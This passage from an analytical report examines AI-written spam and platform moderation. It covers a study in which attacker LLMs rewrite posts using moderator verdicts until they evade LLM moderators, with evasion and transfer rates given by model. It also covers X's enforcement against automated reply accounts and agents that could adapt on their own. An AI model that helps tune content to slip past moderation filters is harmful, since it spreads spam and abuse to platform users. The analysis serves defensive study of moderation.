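Feedback was not enough by itself, since the attacker also needs a capable model that will comply. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the moderator, it missed 37.1% of the original posts and 73.0% of the rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the study's usual attacker model. It missed 39.9% of the rewrites by Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, which was hardly more than its miss rate on the originals. It missed 12.3% when GPT-5.5 was the attacker, mostly because that model refused, issued warnings or wrote harmless versions.

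The procedure always gives the attacker the moderator's verdicts, so it doesn't compare open moderation with hidden moderation. But the researchers also showed one moderator rewrites that the attacker had tuned against another. The attacker here has learned nothing from the filter they need to beat, much like a spammer who tests on a surrogate model. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

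| What the moderator sees | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Original posts | 32% to 37% |
| Rewrites tuned against a different moderator | 49% to 55% |
| Rewrites tuned against this moderator | 73% |

On average, rewriting raised the attacker's success by about 38 percentage points, and about 17 of those points did not depend on answers from the target. By this rough measure, perfect secrecy would remove a little more than half of the attacker's gain, but about half of the posts would still get through. The three moderators followed the same written instructions, so they were more alike than a platform's filter and an attacker's copy of it are likely to be. Secrecy may therefore help more in practice than the table suggests.

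The attack also needed few verdicts from the moderator. An average group contains 22 posts, so 12 rounds take about 260 verdicts. If the moderator blocks half of those attempts and the platform closes an account after ten blocked posts, the search uses up 13 accounts and produces a strategy for any similar post. Delaying each verdict by a day would stretch the 12 rounds to 12 days, but most of the gain comes early, so an attacker could stop after a few rounds.

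Training on ordinary examples did little to help the moderation models. Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models on 5,000 expert-labelled posts. The attacker's success fell by 3 points against one and rose slightly against the other two. Those posts did not come from the attack, so the test doesn't show what regular retraining on the attacker's latest rewrites would achieve.

### Forty changes of method in six months

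X tried to stop automated replies several months before its best-known campaign against them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that from 23 February 2026, software could no longer post replies through X's programming interface unless the original author had mentioned or quoted the account. Automated replies had been appearing within seconds of popular posts.

In late July, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that were still automating replies with chatbots. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects the updates he posted over 24 hours. Kushner (2026) reported in *End of an Era* that Bier left the job about two weeks later.

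According to Bier, most of the accounts posted supposedly expert opinions about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotions from AI companies. He described a spammer, known for the phrase "This guy is a great trader", who had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. When a user mentioned spammers who used Grok, X's chatbot, to write replies, Bier said that X had blocked that method the day before. He said that X usually takes 12 to 18 hours to respond, and that such spam used to last for months at Twitter.

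Forty changes in six months is one every four and a half days. If each method worked for 12 to 18 hours, the spammer was able to operate for 20 to 30 days out of about 180. The real total is probably higher, because X had only recently begun responding that quickly.

This adaptation is persistent, but not clearly faster than before generative models. Instagram follower services responded to blocks within a day or so in 2017, and airline scrapers did so within a couple of hours by 2022. It is also unclear how much a model helped. Bier could still identify the spammer by a stock phrase, which suggests the spammer mostly changed how the replies were posted, not their text.

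Hiding the blocks might have slowed this spammer a little. If secrecy had added one day to each cycle, the spammer would have made about 33 changes instead of 40. But anyone can check whether a reply appears under a popular post, and someone who follows X's defences this closely would probably do so.

Bier's posts gave spammers some information that X could have kept to itself. The owners of the 42,000 accounts already knew they had lost them, but spammers using Grok could learn that X had recognised their method and had not just caught a few accounts. The response time is more useful to them because it shows roughly how long a new method will last. Three months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had let X withhold the exact times of its actions from Danny Mekić for much the same reason. A typical response time reveals less than exact times, but anyone could read it in Bier's posts.

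Publicity may also have deterred some spammers, who have less reason to develop a method if they expect it to last less than a day. Bier gave no figures on how many operators came back, so we can't tell from his posts whether deterrence outweighed the information he gave away. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) quotes a user who still saw many automated replies and suspected that millions of automated accounts remained.

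Open enforcement did help at least one honest user. X notified him that it had marked his account as spam, and he asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. The notice evidently didn't make the reason clear, since he wondered whether he had been flagged for complaining about an app.

### Judging accounts instead of text

In its *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers the first half of the year, Meta says that AI-made content is now nearly standard in many of the threats it tracks. If a model can reword anything, platforms have reason to look at who is posting and how. Meta says it designs its detection around behaviour and technical signals so that it works however convincing the content is.

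Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, and Meta thinks their makers were probably storing them to use or sell once they had aged. This fits the prediction that spammers will spend more on accounts as writing gets cheaper. But it doesn't show that spending has increased, because a black market in accounts existed before generative models. The 575,000 accounts are also few next to the 1.1 billion fake accounts Meta acted against in the last quarter of 2025.

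Meta acted against more than 500,000 accounts and Pages in a separate network that used AI-made posts to attract reactions and find targets for gift-card fraud. This is not the number of victims or of people running the network.

The clearest change of tactics in Meta's report came from Doppelganger, a Russian propaganda campaign. After years of enforcement, the people behind it added several smaller, more varied campaigns to their single high-volume one. Smaller campaigns give the platform fewer similar examples to compare, and it learns less about the others when it removes one. But the change took years, so it is not evidence of quicker adaptation.

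Hutchinson reports that spam exposure on Reddit fell by 20% in a year. That is a closer measure of harm than the number of posts and comments Reddit stops each day, which is 25,000. Reddit now checks for suspicious signals when someone opens an account, uses language models to find coordinated behaviour and asks accounts that look automated to verify themselves.

In July, TikTok was still only planning to test ways to detect accounts that post AI-made spam about politics, finance and medicine, according to *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026).

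X went further in October, when it began asking the owners of suspicious accounts to prove that they are human (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). It had also started using Grok to find accounts that beg for engagement and remove them from the programme that pays creators (Hutchinson, *X updates its engagement bait detection*, 2026). Removing them targets the financial motive that Bier says is behind nearly all spam on X.

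| Measure in 2026 | What the platform judges | Can the account's owner tell? |
|---|---|---|
| X's limit on automated replies | how a reply reaches X | yes, the reply fails |
| X's removal of 42,000 accounts | automated replying | yes |
| X's removal of accounts from creator payments | begging for engagement | yes, when the payments stop |
| X's liveness check | whether a person runs the account | yes |
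| Reddit's verification | whether an account looks automated | yes |

None of the measures in the table tests withholding, because owners can notice all of them. In 2017, Instagram compared spammers it blocked openly with spammers it blocked in secret, but no platform has reported a similar comparison since spammers began using generative models. Published measures are also a biased sample, because platforms have good reason not to announce hidden ones.

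Requiring proof of being human reduces the need for secrecy if the proof is hard to fake. An attacker who meets X's check knows at once that X suspects the account, but knowing this is little help to someone with 1,000 accounts and no one to take the test for them. The check will become less useful if attackers find an easy way past it, as Koobface did with CAPTCHAs and some scrapers did with Instagram's warning.

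### Accounts without a person behind them

An agent is a model that can carry out a task in several steps and adjust to the results. If agents ran spam accounts, they could detect a removal and change their method without waiting for a person to respond.

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents post and comment on their own after a person has given them instructions. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) points out that the platform sees an agent's posts but not its instructions, so spam that blends in is likely to get past a content filter. It proposes a moderator that questions agents to uncover their aims. If the moderator questions every agent whose post passes the filter, a spammer's agent can't infer from being questioned that it is under suspicion.

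X lets approved software write Community Notes, the comments that users add to misleading posts. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Hobbyists and researchers run these contributors with X's permission, so the case shows how quickly a few automated writers can outproduce people, but not how they behave when a platform tries to stop them.

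The 42,000 accounts on X are the closest documented case among spammers. Bier described the practice as using AI to engage with users "without a human in the loop", which covers writing and posting the replies. He referred to the spammer who changed method 40 times as a person, even joking about hiring them, and did not suggest that software had chosen the new methods.

So far, automatic adaptation is better documented in the laboratory than in the field. In Jian and colleagues' tests, models revised their own strategies after each round of verdicts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (2025) describes a bot that learned from a detector's responses to write more like a person, while the detector learned to recognise the bot. The detector also became more robust, so a platform could use the same method to prepare for unfamiliar bots.

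Meta says that it has not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale", and that technical and organizational obstacles still keep them from fully automating their operations. It predicts that defenders will probably not keep their advantage forever. A platform could look for signs of full automation in its own records by measuring how quickly each operator responds to a block and whether responses slow at night. Fast responses at every hour would not prove automation, since some scrapers seem to employ people to watch their bots around the clock.
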